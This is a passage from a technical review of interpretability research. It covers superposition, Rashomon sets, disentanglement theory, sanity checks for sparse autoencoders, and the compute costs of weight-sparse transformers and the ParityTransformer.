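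They then examined four families of open language models with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and measured the overlaps between the directions that the models use to predict tokens. The squared overlaps fell roughly as 1/m. The loss, minus a constant for the unpredictability of language, fell as 1/m to the power 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the toy networks' exponent of 1.

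This match is suggestive, but Liu and colleagues did not compare language models trained with and without superposition, and they acknowledge that they have not solved even the toy model rigorously. Their measurements also show that overlapping directions can still be legible. The directions for some 50,000 tokens overlap heavily in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions, yet each is labeled by its token.

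### Many models that are equally good

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, called it a "myth" that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Rudin argued that if a great many different models are about equally accurate, at least one of them is probably readable.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, made this precise. They define the Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime, as all models whose training loss is within a chosen tolerance θ of the best:

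R(F, θ) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ min L + θ}.

Suppose F contains 100,000 models and 1% of them are in the set of good models. A simpler class of 526 models drawn at random from F would have a more than 99% chance of containing at least one good model. The researchers point out that real classes of simple models are not random samples. Their more realistic argument is that simple functions often lie close to complicated ones. For instance, a shallow decision tree can approximate many deeper ones, so a large enough region of good deep trees should include a shallow one.

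They also proved a guarantee about new data. Let γ be the extra loss on new data of some simple model, compared with the best complex one. With probability at least 1 − ε, the best training loss in the simple class is then no more than

(the best complex model's loss on new data) + γ + b√[log(1/ε)/2n],

where n is the number of examples and b is the largest possible loss. With 10,000 examples, losses between 0 and 1, and 99% confidence, the last term is only 0.015. However, nobody can check in advance that γ is small, because that depends on data that the researcher has not seen.

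For example, *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compares methods for predicting loan defaults from 23 features. An eight-layer neural network was right 72.2% of the time, boosted decision trees 72.3%, and a readable two-layer additive model 73.8%. Each figure has a margin of about two points, so these are effectively ties. A single decision tree with seven leaves also reached about 72%. In criminal justice, Rudin reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict re-arrest as well as COMPAS, a commercial system that uses more than 130 inputs.

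Equally accurate models can rely on different variables. In the credit data, scrambling a measure of revolving debt raised the loss of a logistic regression by 23% but did not affect the additive model. So someone who understands the additive model has not learned how the others work. Rudin advises using the readable model to make the decisions, which avoids this problem.

### Why a constraint can help on new data

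The inequality between C and F applies to training loss, and noisy data can reverse the ranking on new cases. Suppose a simple rule determines the right answer, but 20% of the recorded yes-or-no answers are wrong at random. A model that memorises the records has a training error of zero. On similar new cases with fresh random mistakes, its answers differ from the records 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time. The simple rule has an error of 20% on both sets. A constraint that prevented memorisation would raise the training error and improve the predictions.

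Rudin and colleagues think noise explains why simple models do so well on tabular data. Noise makes overfitting easier, so researchers choose a simpler class of models, and simpler classes tend to contain a larger share of good models. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) found that, on 19 datasets, the share of good models fell as the decision trees or linear models became more complex.

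Readability can also improve performance in a way that a comparison on fixed data doesn't measure. When Rudin helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. But because people could read the simple models, they found errors in the data and false assumptions about how it was generated, and correcting these improved performance significantly.

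### Why results on tables may not carry over to language

The argument from many good models is convincing for loans and re-arrests, but its own proponents limit its scope. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, applies it to problems where the outcome is partly random even when the input is known. For example, two people with identical credit records may behave differently. Rudin says that vision and language are not random in this way, since a photograph of a chair always shows a chair, and that very complex networks dominate both. Rudin and colleagues add that the set of good models can be extremely small when a complicated function determines the answers without noise. They say this is why simplifying an already chosen model generally does involve a trade-off. Methods that describe finished models, such as sparse autoencoders, have to do this kind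 of simplifying.

Language has some noise, since many words could follow "I went to the". But noise forces a model to be simple only when there is too little data to average it out. Language models train on enormous amounts of text, so they can learn faint and rare patterns that would look like chance in 10,000 loan records. Training also passes over most of the text far fewer times than it would over a small table, so a constraint has less overfitting to prevent.

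Rarity also affects how small a performance gap must be for two models to count as equally good. A gap of one or two percentage points is reasonable in credit scoring, where random variation is that large. But a language model can lack thousands of rare facts and have only a slightly higher average loss, and closing a small gap in loss can take most of the training compute.

The inputs also differ, since tables usually have columns that people already understand. Rudin's idea of a simple model is one that fits on an index card. The counting argument shows that a model that must store millions of unrelated facts cannot be that short. It does not rule out a very long model made of readable parts, but the research on tables provides little evidence about whether such a model exists.

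Image classifiers provide a partial test of whether full performance needs unreadable representations. Rudin describes classifiers with an added final layer that compares parts of a photograph with learned examples, such as the head of a typical blue jay. They were about as accurate as the networks they were built from, and *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) counts them as evidence that the equally good models for a task can include readable deep ones. The comparison is easy to follow, but the layers before it, which determine what counts as similar, are still an ordinary deep network.

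### Paying with width instead of accuracy

Replacing the pentagon with five dimensions, one per feature, makes the error zero whichever features are active. The original W had 2 × 5 = 10 weights, any of which could be nonzero. The wider W has 5 × 5 = 25, but only five need to be nonzero. A computer that skips zeros would do half as many multiplications as before, while one that processes every entry would do two and a half times as many.

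The proof of a trade-off at fixed width doesn't settle whether full performance needs unreadable representations. Elhage and colleagues point out that a model is really limited by its computation, not its number of neurons. A mixture of experts separates the two by dividing the network into blocks and running only a few on each input. They think superposition would probably not be optimal if only active neurons used computation, because each mixed neuron could then be split into several dedicated ones without using more computation. They based this on preliminary work and called the assumption that inactive neurons use no computation too optimistic for real hardware.

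Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse transformers show that width can help in practice. At a fixed model size, removing more weights made circuits smaller but raised the loss. When they enlarged the model without adding nonzero weights, circuits got smaller and the loss fell. A larger model has more places to put each connection. Specifying which L₀ of N weights are nonzero takes roughly L₀ log N bits, so a larger N lets the model express more with the same number of nonzero weights. However, Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

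Once width can vary, the natural way to measure a capability penalty is to divide the readable model's training compute by that of an ordinary model with the same loss. If this ratio is finite, the readable model can match the ordinary one with enough extra compute. If the readable model's loss levels off above the ordinary model's, no amount of compute will let it catch up.

*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) measured such a ratio. Before each MLP, the model rewrites its activations as a few entries from a very large dictionary, and only those entries pass through. The dictionary would take a lot of memory to store and time to load, so the chip calculates each entry's direction from its index number as needed. The directions still overlap, but never by more than about 0.045 at a width of 2,048.

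Mack and colleagues' model with 1.3 billion parameters reached a loss of 2.81 after 20 billion tokens, while an ordinary model of that size reached 2.83 after only 3 billion. Including the compute used by the bottlenecks, they estimate that their model takes 8 to 14 times as much compute to train to a similar level, far less than the 100 to 1,000 times that Gao and colleagues estimated for weight-sparse models. At this scale, the penalty for the readable design was extra compute, not a limit on how low its loss could go.

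Extra width can solve only the problem of overlap. A network with a separate neuron for every feature might still have millions of features, including some for which people have no concept.

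## Whether a small information budget selects meaningful features

People can understand a network with one feature per neuron only if the features mean something to them. Sceptics doubt that a small information budget makes meaningful features more likely, because bits measure how many possibilities a message rules out, regardless of what those possibilities are.

### Why the shortest code need not be readable

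An ideally compressed message looks like random noise. If one position in a message is 1 nine times out of ten, it carries only 0.47 bits of information, and a better code would use the space more fully. Any other pattern, such as a bit that tends to match the next one, also wastes space. A code is as short as possible only when no patterns are left and each bit is as unpredictable as a coin toss. This is why a compressed file looks like gibberish in a text editor.

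Codes of the same length can also differ in how readable they are. Suppose a message has to identify one of eight equally likely animals, one for each combination of answers to three questions: whether it flies, whether it eats meat and whether it is active at night. Three bits are enough, and each bit could answer one question. But a 3-bit limit allows all 40,320 ways of assigning the eight codes to the animals, and only 48 of those have every bit answer one of the three questions.

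This objection is weaker against an information bottleneck than against file compression. The bottleneck of Tishby and colleagues keeps information that predicts the outcome, so it influences which distinctions are kept. But it doesn't affect how they are arranged in the message, and people need a sensible arrangement to read the message one part at a time.

### The hope behind the β-VAE

The β-VAE is a well-known attempt to get readable units by tightening the bottleneck. It is a version of the variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image x into a short list of noisy numbers z and rebuilds the image from them. Training minimises the loss that Alemi and colleagues used, except that the network predicts the image instead of a label. An ordinary VAE has β = 1, and a larger β tightens the bottleneck.

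Researchers who use these methods assume that a few factors of variation, such as an object's size, position and colour, account for most of the differences between images. They call a representation disentangled if changing one factor changes only one number in z. The β-VAE might achieve this because its reference distribution treats the numbers as independent, which discourages overlap in the information they carry. A small budget might also make the encoder represent the most useful factor before the others. One variant, AnnealedVAE, starts with a very tight limit and gradually loosens it so that the encoder can learn the factors one at a time.

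### The same data and the same bits on different axes

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that unlabelled data cannot guarantee this result, however much of it there is. The main idea is easiest to see with two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, that each follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define two new variables by turning the axes 45°:

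u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

Each new variable has a variance of ½ + ½ = 1, and the two are uncorrelated, so, like the original pair, they are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. A scatter plot of either pair shows the same round cloud.

If z₁ is an object's size and z₂ is its brightness, then u₁ is high for large, bright objects and u₂ is high for small, bright ones. A decoder that receives u₁ and u₂ can rotate the axes back before it draws the object, so it produces the same images. Both codes also carry the same information, because each can be calculated from the other. Comparing the images or the number of bits therefore cannot show that size and brightness are the natural axes.

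For any two or more independent factors with a probability density, the theorem shows that infinitely many transformations leave their distribution unchanged while making every new variable depend on every factor. If the factors are uniform, for example, one can stretch each axis until the distribution is Gaussian, rotate the axes and then undo the stretching. A method that finds the right factors in one case would find the wrong ones in another with identical data. A method can succeed only if it favours some solutions over others and that bias suits the data.

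Locatello and colleagues then trained more than 12,000 models to see how well such methods work in practice. They used six methods, including the β-VAE and AnnealedVAE, on seven sets of simple images. For each method, they tried six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds, the numbers that determine a network's starting weights. They knew which factors had generated the images, so they could score how well each model separated those factors.

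The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed. A bad setting with a lucky seed often beat a good setting with an unlucky one. No rule for choosing the penalty strength worked consistently, and measures that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, did not reliably identify the best models.

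Stronger penalties generally made the noisy messages less correlated, as intended. But in most methods they made the means of those messages more correlated, and researchers normally use the means as the representation.

This is strong evidence that tightening a bottleneck doesn't reliably separate the factors of variation. But the images were simple, and the researchers fixed the range of penalties in advance, so other settings might have done better. They also measured whether the models separated known factors, not whether people could interpret the result.

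### What can choose the axes

Locatello and colleagues recommended stating explicitly the extra assumptions needed to separate the factors. Weak supervision is one way to do this. For example, someone could supply pairs of images and guarantee that only one factor differs within each pair. If size increases by 1, the separate code changes by 1 in one number, while the mixed code changes by about 0.71 in both. Training can then favour codes in which only one number changes. The images need no size labels, but choosing the pairs supplies information that the images alone do not contain. Video may provide similar clues, since some things change from one frame to the next while others stay the same.

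Real data may also have structure that the theorem ignores. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) acknowledges that some models may naturally converge on the true factors for this reason. Suppose that size and brightness usually stay at their average values and rarely change together. Most points on a plot of the two would then lie along a cross, and turning the axes would turn the cross too. A method that looks for rarely active parts could find the arms of the cross, much as Olshausen and Field's algorithm found edges. However, Locatello and colleagues note that independent non-Gaussian factors can be recovered when they combine linearly to produce the data, but generally not when they combine nonlinearly.

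A constraint can also favour particular axes. The β-VAE does this to some extent because it adds noise to each number separately. If size matters much more to the image than brightness, a code with separate axes can send size precisely and brightness roughly. With mixed axes, both numbers must be precise to keep size from blurring, and the extra precision raises the penalty. This preference disappears if both factors need the same precision. Penalising energy use while requiring activity to be non-negative can favour separate axes more strongly.

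All these remedies use something other than the number of bits to identify the axes. The theorem therefore shows that a small budget is not enough by itself, but a budget could still help when combined with the right assumptions.

### Explanation scores for untrained models

Sparse autoencoders add one such assumption, that only a few dictionary entries are active at once. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers often judge the entries by automated explanation scores. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson et al., 2025) tested whether these scores would be lower for a model that had learned nothing.

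They trained autoencoders on the activations of Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. For comparison, they used the same models before training, and versions whose trained weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average size and spread. Their control was a model in which each word received a new random representation every time it appeared, so there was no consistent pattern to find. They calculated fuzzing scores for 100 entries from each autoencoder.

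With the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Random versions of the smallest models scored lower than the trained ones, but the gap narrowed as model size increased. The trained and random versions often had similar reconstruction scores too.

The main reason seems to be that an untrained network still gives each word a consistent pattern of activations. An autoencoder can find that pattern. An entry that responds to a single word is also easy to explain. One entry from an untrained model responded to "trainers" in texts about tennis coaches, running shoes and medical simulators. Another, from a randomised model, responded to "Stark" in both "Starkville" and "Tony Stark". These entries are easy to explain, but they describe the text more than anything the model has learned.

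Heap and colleagues also found a measure that did separate trained models from random ones: the entropy of the words that activated each entry. This entropy is low if the entry responds to only one or two words. It rose in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if the features were becoming more abstract, but not in the random models. In the largest model, only the trained version had entries that responded to many different words and still received good explanations.

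The result is therefore evidence against the scores more than against the autoencoders. Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders find nothing extra in trained models. They cite earlier work in which explanation scores distinguished trained one-layer models from random ones, and in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. A contributor to the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that interpretability researchers, including Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks, accepted the results but attributed them partly to the scoring method.

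### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomised the autoencoder instead. They began with artificial data made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 features active at once. They gave four types of autoencoder the correct dictionary size and the correct average number of active entries. They counted a feature as recovered if a dictionary entry had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

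When all the features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. At the same average sparsity, BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active entries over a batch instead of the number for each example, recovered 3 of the 3,200. It still explained about 67% of the variance.

In a more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others recovered between 7% and 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. A good reconstruction score therefore gives researchers little assurance that they have found rare features, such as signs of an unusual but dangerous behaviour.

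Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on two open language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. One baseline fixed the decoder's directions at random values. Another let them move only slightly, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. A third fixed the encoder's directions at random values, so training could adjust only the threshold above which an entry's activity counted and what the entry contributed to the reconstruction.

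The table shows results for BatchTopK autoencoders on Gemma with about 160 active entries. The probing test finds the single entry that best predicts a concept, such as whether a review is positive. Random guessing scores 0.5. The editing test swaps entries between words such as "Paris" and "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts, such as the language people speak in Paris.

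| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Automated explanations were accurate 88% of the time for the decoder that stayed near its random start and 90% for the fully trained autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual tests cannot confirm that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. They suggest that a dictionary with tens of thousands of entries will contain some that match a given concept by chance.

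This conclusion is sound, but the trained autoencoders were still better overall than the random baselines. Across models, layers and baselines, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The best baseline was also far from random. An entry with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still reach 0.6 with a meaningful direction, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Raising the minimum similarity to the start from 0.8 to 0.95 lowers that 0.6 to about 0.31, but the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, so this freedom does not fully explain the baseline's editing score.

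A random decoder is also a weak check on the probing and explanation scores. Both depend on when an entry is active, which is controlled by the encoder, and the encoder was still trained. When the encoder was random instead, only about 30% of entries had explanation scores above 0.7. Explanation scores can therefore show that an autoencoder has learned something, if the baseline randomises the encoder.

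Other comparisons also suggest that training matters. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used a random decoder as a baseline for numerical summaries of Earth-observation data. On one set, with 16 active entries, the random decoder left 47% of the variance unexplained, compared with 8.4% for a trained autoencoder. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), the true features of small artificial problems were easier to find when starting from a trained dictionary (a recovery score of 0.87 out of 1) than from a random one (0.30). On large problems, neither starting point led to a good dictionary.

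Mack and colleagues hypothesise that any large set of nearly perpendicular directions will produce interpretable features if the model must pass its activations through only a few of them during training. The features in their models did at least as well on probing tests as those of autoencoders fitted to ordinary models, and better on several tests that changed the model's behaviour. However, additional loss terms that rewarded distinctive activity and accurate reconstruction also improved some interpretability scores, so sparsity was not the only reason the features were interpretable.

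### Different seeds, different features

If a sparsity limit picked out a model's true features, autoencoders trained on the same model should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seed, with the data in the same order. They counted an entry as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of a single entry in the other autoencoder.

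Only 30% of the entries were shared for a dictionary of about 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for one of about 33,000 entries on a small Pythia model. Among nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of the entries in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched entries were still easy to understand. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865. The entry's nearest counterpart in the other autoencoder had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. A single autoencoder can therefore miss features that people would recognise. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating its dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

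A tighter limit on active entries increased the overlap, but the type of limit also mattered. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK ones even at the same sparsity, which fits Delisle and Tan's finding that a small L1 penalty greatly increased agreement.

Longer training also increases the overlap, so a low overlap may partly reflect incomplete training. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) used a stricter threshold of 0.9 and found an overlap of about 20% after 200 million training activations. The overlap was almost zero when similar autoencoders trained repeatedly on a sample of only 12,288 activations.

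Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that entries reappeared, on average, in about 75% of the other runs, though most reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. They matched only the decoder directions and used a smaller dictionary than Paulo and Belrose, so the two papers' figures are not directly comparable.

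Gerasimov and colleagues also removed random samples of stable and unstable entries, taking four times as many unstable ones because those were active less often. Removing the stable entries did much more damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Unstable entries tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words, while stable ones more often represented phrases and broader meanings.

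The unstable directions differed individually between runs, but together they occupied much the same part of the activation space each time, so they were not simply noise. This resembles the rotated Gaussian, where the plane is fixed but nothing determines the directions of the axes. For these features, a person can probably trust the region an autoencoder finds, but not the label on each direction.

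### An experiment that would decide it

To test whether a small budget itself makes features meaningful, researchers would have to vary only the number of bits. They could train the same network on the same data with several information limits and many seeds, keeping the number of channels, the type of noise and any penalty on activity or energy fixed. Locatello and colleagues came close by varying the penalty strength while keeping the architecture the same, but they did not test whether people could interpret the results.

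Comparing large and small budgets directly would be misleading, because a 2-bit message is easier to describe than a 16-bit one whatever it stands for. Each trained model therefore needs controls that use the same number of bits. For the bicycle model, one control could group the hours of the day at random. Another could keep the trained model's distinctions but mix them across its channels, as in the rotated Gaussian.

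People would describe what each channel represents and predict how changing that channel would affect the output. If a small budget selects meaningful features, the trained models should beat their controls by a wider margin as the budget shrinks. If the margin stays the same, the budget determines only the number of distinctions, and their meaning comes from the data or from the other preferences in training.

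The result would be only as reliable as the tests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, a standard set of measures for sparse autoencoders. Two of the measures failed several checks, including whether scores track the right answer on artificial data. The others varied more between repeated evaluations than researchers had assumed. The researchers should repeat each measurement, run every test on an untrained network too, and discard any test that the untrained network passes.

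## What the constraints have cost, and whether the cost grows with scale

Several groups have built information constraints into language models and published enough detail to estimate the penalty. The estimates range from almost nothing to a thousand times the compute of an ordinary model. Much of this variation arises because the groups limited different things and gained different amounts of legibility.

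### A few codes from a long list

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman made an early attempt in *Codebook Features* (2023). Each layer has a codebook, a long list of learned directions, and passes on only the few codes that best match its activations. The codes are discrete, so the layer's output shows which codes matched best but not how strongly each applies.

This makes the budget easy to calculate. If a layer may pass 8 codes out of 10,000, its message can carry at most about 91 bits, the number needed to identify the selection. A layer of 1,024 activations with 8 bits each can carry 8,192 bits, about 90 times as many.

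According to Mack and colleagues, the codebook researchers found interpretable features and could steer small models of 410 million parameters, but did not address the extra compute and memory that such wide layers need. Mack and colleagues' own tests give some idea of both. Adding an ordinary learned dictionary to every layer of a 1.3-billion-parameter model raised the total to 4.5 billion parameters, and each token took 3.15 times as long to process. Larger dictionaries slowed a smaller model 16-fold and, with the team's usual setup, did not fit in memory in the 1.3-billion-parameter model.

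### One weight in a thousand

Gao and colleagues limit a model's connections instead of its messages. After every training step, they keep the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The model starts dense, and the limit tightens over roughly the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand ends up nonzero. They also allow only a quarter of the activations at each point to be nonzero.

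We can estimate what this limit means in bits. When one weight in a thousand is nonzero, recording the position of each nonzero weight takes about 11.4 bits. If its value takes another 8 bits, a model with 10 million nonzero weights needs about 194 million bits, the same as a dense model with about 24 million 8-bit weights. The sparse model's advantage is that each neuron has few connections for a person to follow, since its description isn't especially short for its number of nonzero weights.

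Weight-sparse models have circuits about 16 times smaller than those of dense models, but they take 100 to 1,000 times the compute to train and run. Gao and colleagues expect to reduce this, because their current method leaves many neurons permanently inactive and doesn't yet use software designed for sparse matrices. But they doubt that models with zeros scattered through their weights will ever be as efficient as dense ones, and they consider it infeasible to train a frontier model this way.

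### The circuit that closes a quotation

The clearest example of what this compute produces is a circuit for closing strings in Python. A string must close with the same type of quotation mark that opened it, single or double, so the model has to find the opening mark, which may be many tokens back, and copy its type.

The first step happens in the model's earliest MLP, where two neurons respond to opening quotation marks. One is positive for both single and double marks, so it detects that a quotation has opened. The other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones, so it distinguishes the two types.

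The second step happens in an attention head in a later layer. The head compares a query from the current token with a key from each token so far. It then averages the tokens' values, giving more weight to tokens whose keys match the query. In this circuit, the detector supplies the key, the type neuron supplies the value, and the query at the final token is always positive.

Suppose the query multiplied by the key is 5 at the opening quotation mark and 0 at 20 other tokens. Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of these scores, and the exponentials are about 148 and 1. The opening mark gets 148/168, or 88%, of the weight. If its value is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, and the other tokens' values are 0, the head outputs +0.88 or −0.88. The model predicts a closing double mark when the output is positive and a closing single mark when it is negative.

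The full circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a plain-language account of the work, reports that the circuit still performs the task when the researchers remove the rest of the model, and that the model fails when they delete the circuit's connections. The circuit is close to fully legible, since a person can say what each part represents and predict the effect of changing it. Gao and colleagues removed the rest of the model by fixing each node outside the circuit at its average activation, which they acknowledge is an imperfect test of faithfulness.

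The quotation circuit is also an easy case. Its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses only nine of them, so a person might find it without knowing the task in advance. A circuit that tracks whether a variable is a set or a string uses components with 100 connections. The circuit that counts brackets uses components with 283, and the components that the simplified explanation leaves out have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues think it would be difficult to trace the bracket circuit without data from the task. All three circuits come from small models trained only on Python code.

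Gao and colleagues found that training on more tokens did not solve this problem, because it lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. Making the models wider helps, but those with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights have been hard to keep readable.

OpenAI suggests two ways around the inefficiency of training sparse models: finding more efficient training methods, and using sparse models to explain existing dense ones. Gao and colleagues tried the second by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned "bridges" that translate between their activations. They gave the models a string that opened with a double quotation mark, then changed the sparse model's representation of the quotation mark's type. Translating this change into the dense model made it much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. A similar test on when to write a colon had a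 weaker effect. If bridges worked at scale, the model in use would keep its full capability. Explaining a frontier model's behaviour on all kinds of text would still take too much compute, so Gao and colleagues propose concentrating on narrow but important behaviours such as deception.

### Describing weights one at a time

Gao and colleagues chose tasks, then looked for the circuits that perform them. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) started instead with single weights and asked whether a person could describe when each one matters.

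They set a weight to zero and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each describing what those places had in common. For instance, removing one weight mainly changed predictions around words for speech, such as "called" and "shouted".

A good description should apply exactly where the weight matters. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010 nats. If restoring it only where the description applies cuts that increase to 0.0001, the description recovers 90% of the effect. If restoring it only everywhere else cuts the increase to 0.0008, the excluded positions account for 20%. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, or 0.8, which is above the pass mark of 0.75. A description also fails if it applies to more than half of all positions.

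Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that 12 to 31% of weights in sparse models have a single short description, but the rate depends heavily on how strict the test is. The table gives the share of sampled nonzero weights that pass on the text used to write the description, and the share that pass reliably across ten samples of new text.

| Model | Same text | New text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python by Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 15.0% |
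| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense general model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The two models trained on stories give the fairest comparison, because they have the same architecture and differ in whether training limited their weights. On new text, the sparse model had about six times as many weights with a reliable description. The dense models scored much higher on the original text, which shows how easily a language model can find a pattern that does not hold on new text.

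This is good evidence that weight sparsity makes individual weights more legible, but most weights remain unexplained. Even in the best model, about 85% of the nonzero weights did not pass the strictest test. Coverage was better among the weights with the largest effects, about a quarter of which had a reliable description in the sparse models. Describing when a weight matters also does not explain what it does, and the study covered only MLP weights.

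### A dictionary that the chip can calculate

With the ParityTransformer, Mack and colleagues try to get the benefits of a codebook without storing one. Its sparse layers pass each MLP only a few dictionary entries, and a simple rule determines each entry's direction from its number.

The rule sets each coordinate of an entry's direction by parity, meaning whether a count is even or odd. Each coordinate uses its own fixed selection of the binary digits of the entry's number. If the selected digits contain an even number of ones, the coordinate is +1/√d, where d is the width of the layer. If the number is odd, it is −1/√d. For example, entry 5 is 101 in binary. A coordinate that uses the first and third digits has two ones, so its value is +1/√d. A coordinate that uses only the first digit has one, so its value is −1/√d.

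Any two directions agree on about half their coordinates, which makes them nearly perpendicular, if the digits that each coordinate checks are chosen suitably. Mack and colleagues used the theory of error-correcting codes to choose the digits, at the suggestion of the AI model Claude Opus 4.6. At a width of 2,048, the rule can generate more than four million directions from a table of 2,048 rows with 22 binary digits each. The table is small enough for the chip to keep in its fastest memory.

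The model also avoids comparing its activations with every entry. In the 1.3-billion-parameter version, the first 2,048 entries are the individual activations, so scoring them requires no calculation. The model keeps the 16 with the largest magnitude. Each of these "parents" has a fixed set of "children" among 32,768 parity entries, and the model scores only those children and keeps the best 32. In a three-level version, each parent has 256 children, so the model makes at most 4,096 comparisons at the second level instead of 32,768.

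An MLP therefore receives 48 active entries per token. Identifying which 16 of 2,048 entries are active takes about 132 bits, and identifying which 32 of 32,768 are active takes about 362. With 8 bits for each coefficient, the total is at most about 880 bits, compared with 16,384 for the full activations at the same precision. This constrains the information each MLP receives, but the attention heads still read the full activations, which also pass around each MLP to the next layer. When Mack and colleagues tried putting the sparse layer before attention as well, the loss was similar but the features seemed less interpretable.

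### Eight times the compute, or fourteen

A ParityTransformer needs more training tokens to reach a given loss, and it takes longer to process each one. Multiplying these two factors gives the overall penalty.

| Model size | Tokens needed, relative to a dense model | Time per token, relative to a dense model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 200 million parameters | 9.4 | 1.47 | 13.8 |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 6.7 | 1.22 | 8.2 |

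The extra tokens are needed only during training, so running the finished model should take much less than eight times the compute of running a dense model of the same size. Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute whenever they run.

The penalty appears to fall as the model grows, but the two measurements are not quite comparable. Training usually ends by gradually lowering the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, which reduces the loss considerably. The large dense model completed this step on a schedule planned for 3 billion tokens. Mack and colleagues stopped the small dense model at 2.13 billion tokens of a planned 10 billion, before its learning rate had started to fall. On a schedule planned for its actual length, the small dense model would probably have needed fewer tokens, which would make the penalty at that size higher than 14.

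A second large dense model, trained on a schedule planned for 26 billion tokens, took 6.82 billion to reach a similar loss, more than twice as many as the one with the shorter schedule. Correcting for the schedules would therefore strengthen the case that the penalty falls with size.

Another difference, in training length, points the other way. Both ParityTransformers trained on 20 billion tokens, about 100 per parameter for the small model but only 15 for the large one. The small model was further along in training, when each improvement takes more tokens, and this alone could make its penalty higher. The large dense model saw only 2.3 tokens per parameter, so a smaller dense model trained for longer might have reached the same loss with less compute. The penalty at this scale would then be more than eightfold. With only two sizes, we can't separate the effect of scale from the effect of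 training length.

The figure of 14 also combines results from different small models. The two-level version took 1.47 times as long per token, but its loss was slightly worse than the dense model's. The three-level version matched the dense model's loss but took 2.06 times as long, which gives a penalty of about 19.

### What the ParityTransformer gained

Mack and colleagues compared the ParityTransformer's features with those of sparse autoencoders trained on a dense model of similar loss. On a probing test, the ParityTransformer scored 0.802 and the two types of autoencoder scored 0.786 and 0.769. It also had almost no feature absorption, in which a feature for a general concept fails to activate because a more specific feature activates instead. For example, a feature for words starting with "s" might not activate on "snake" because "snake" has its own feature.

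The ParityTransformer did worse on automated explanations, scoring 0.796 against 0.859 and 0.891. The gap is notable because, of these tests, this one comes closest to measuring whether a person could say what an entry stands for. Still, both the probing and explanation results are weak evidence, because trained autoencoders only modestly outperform partly random ones on probing, and untrained models can also get high explanation scores.

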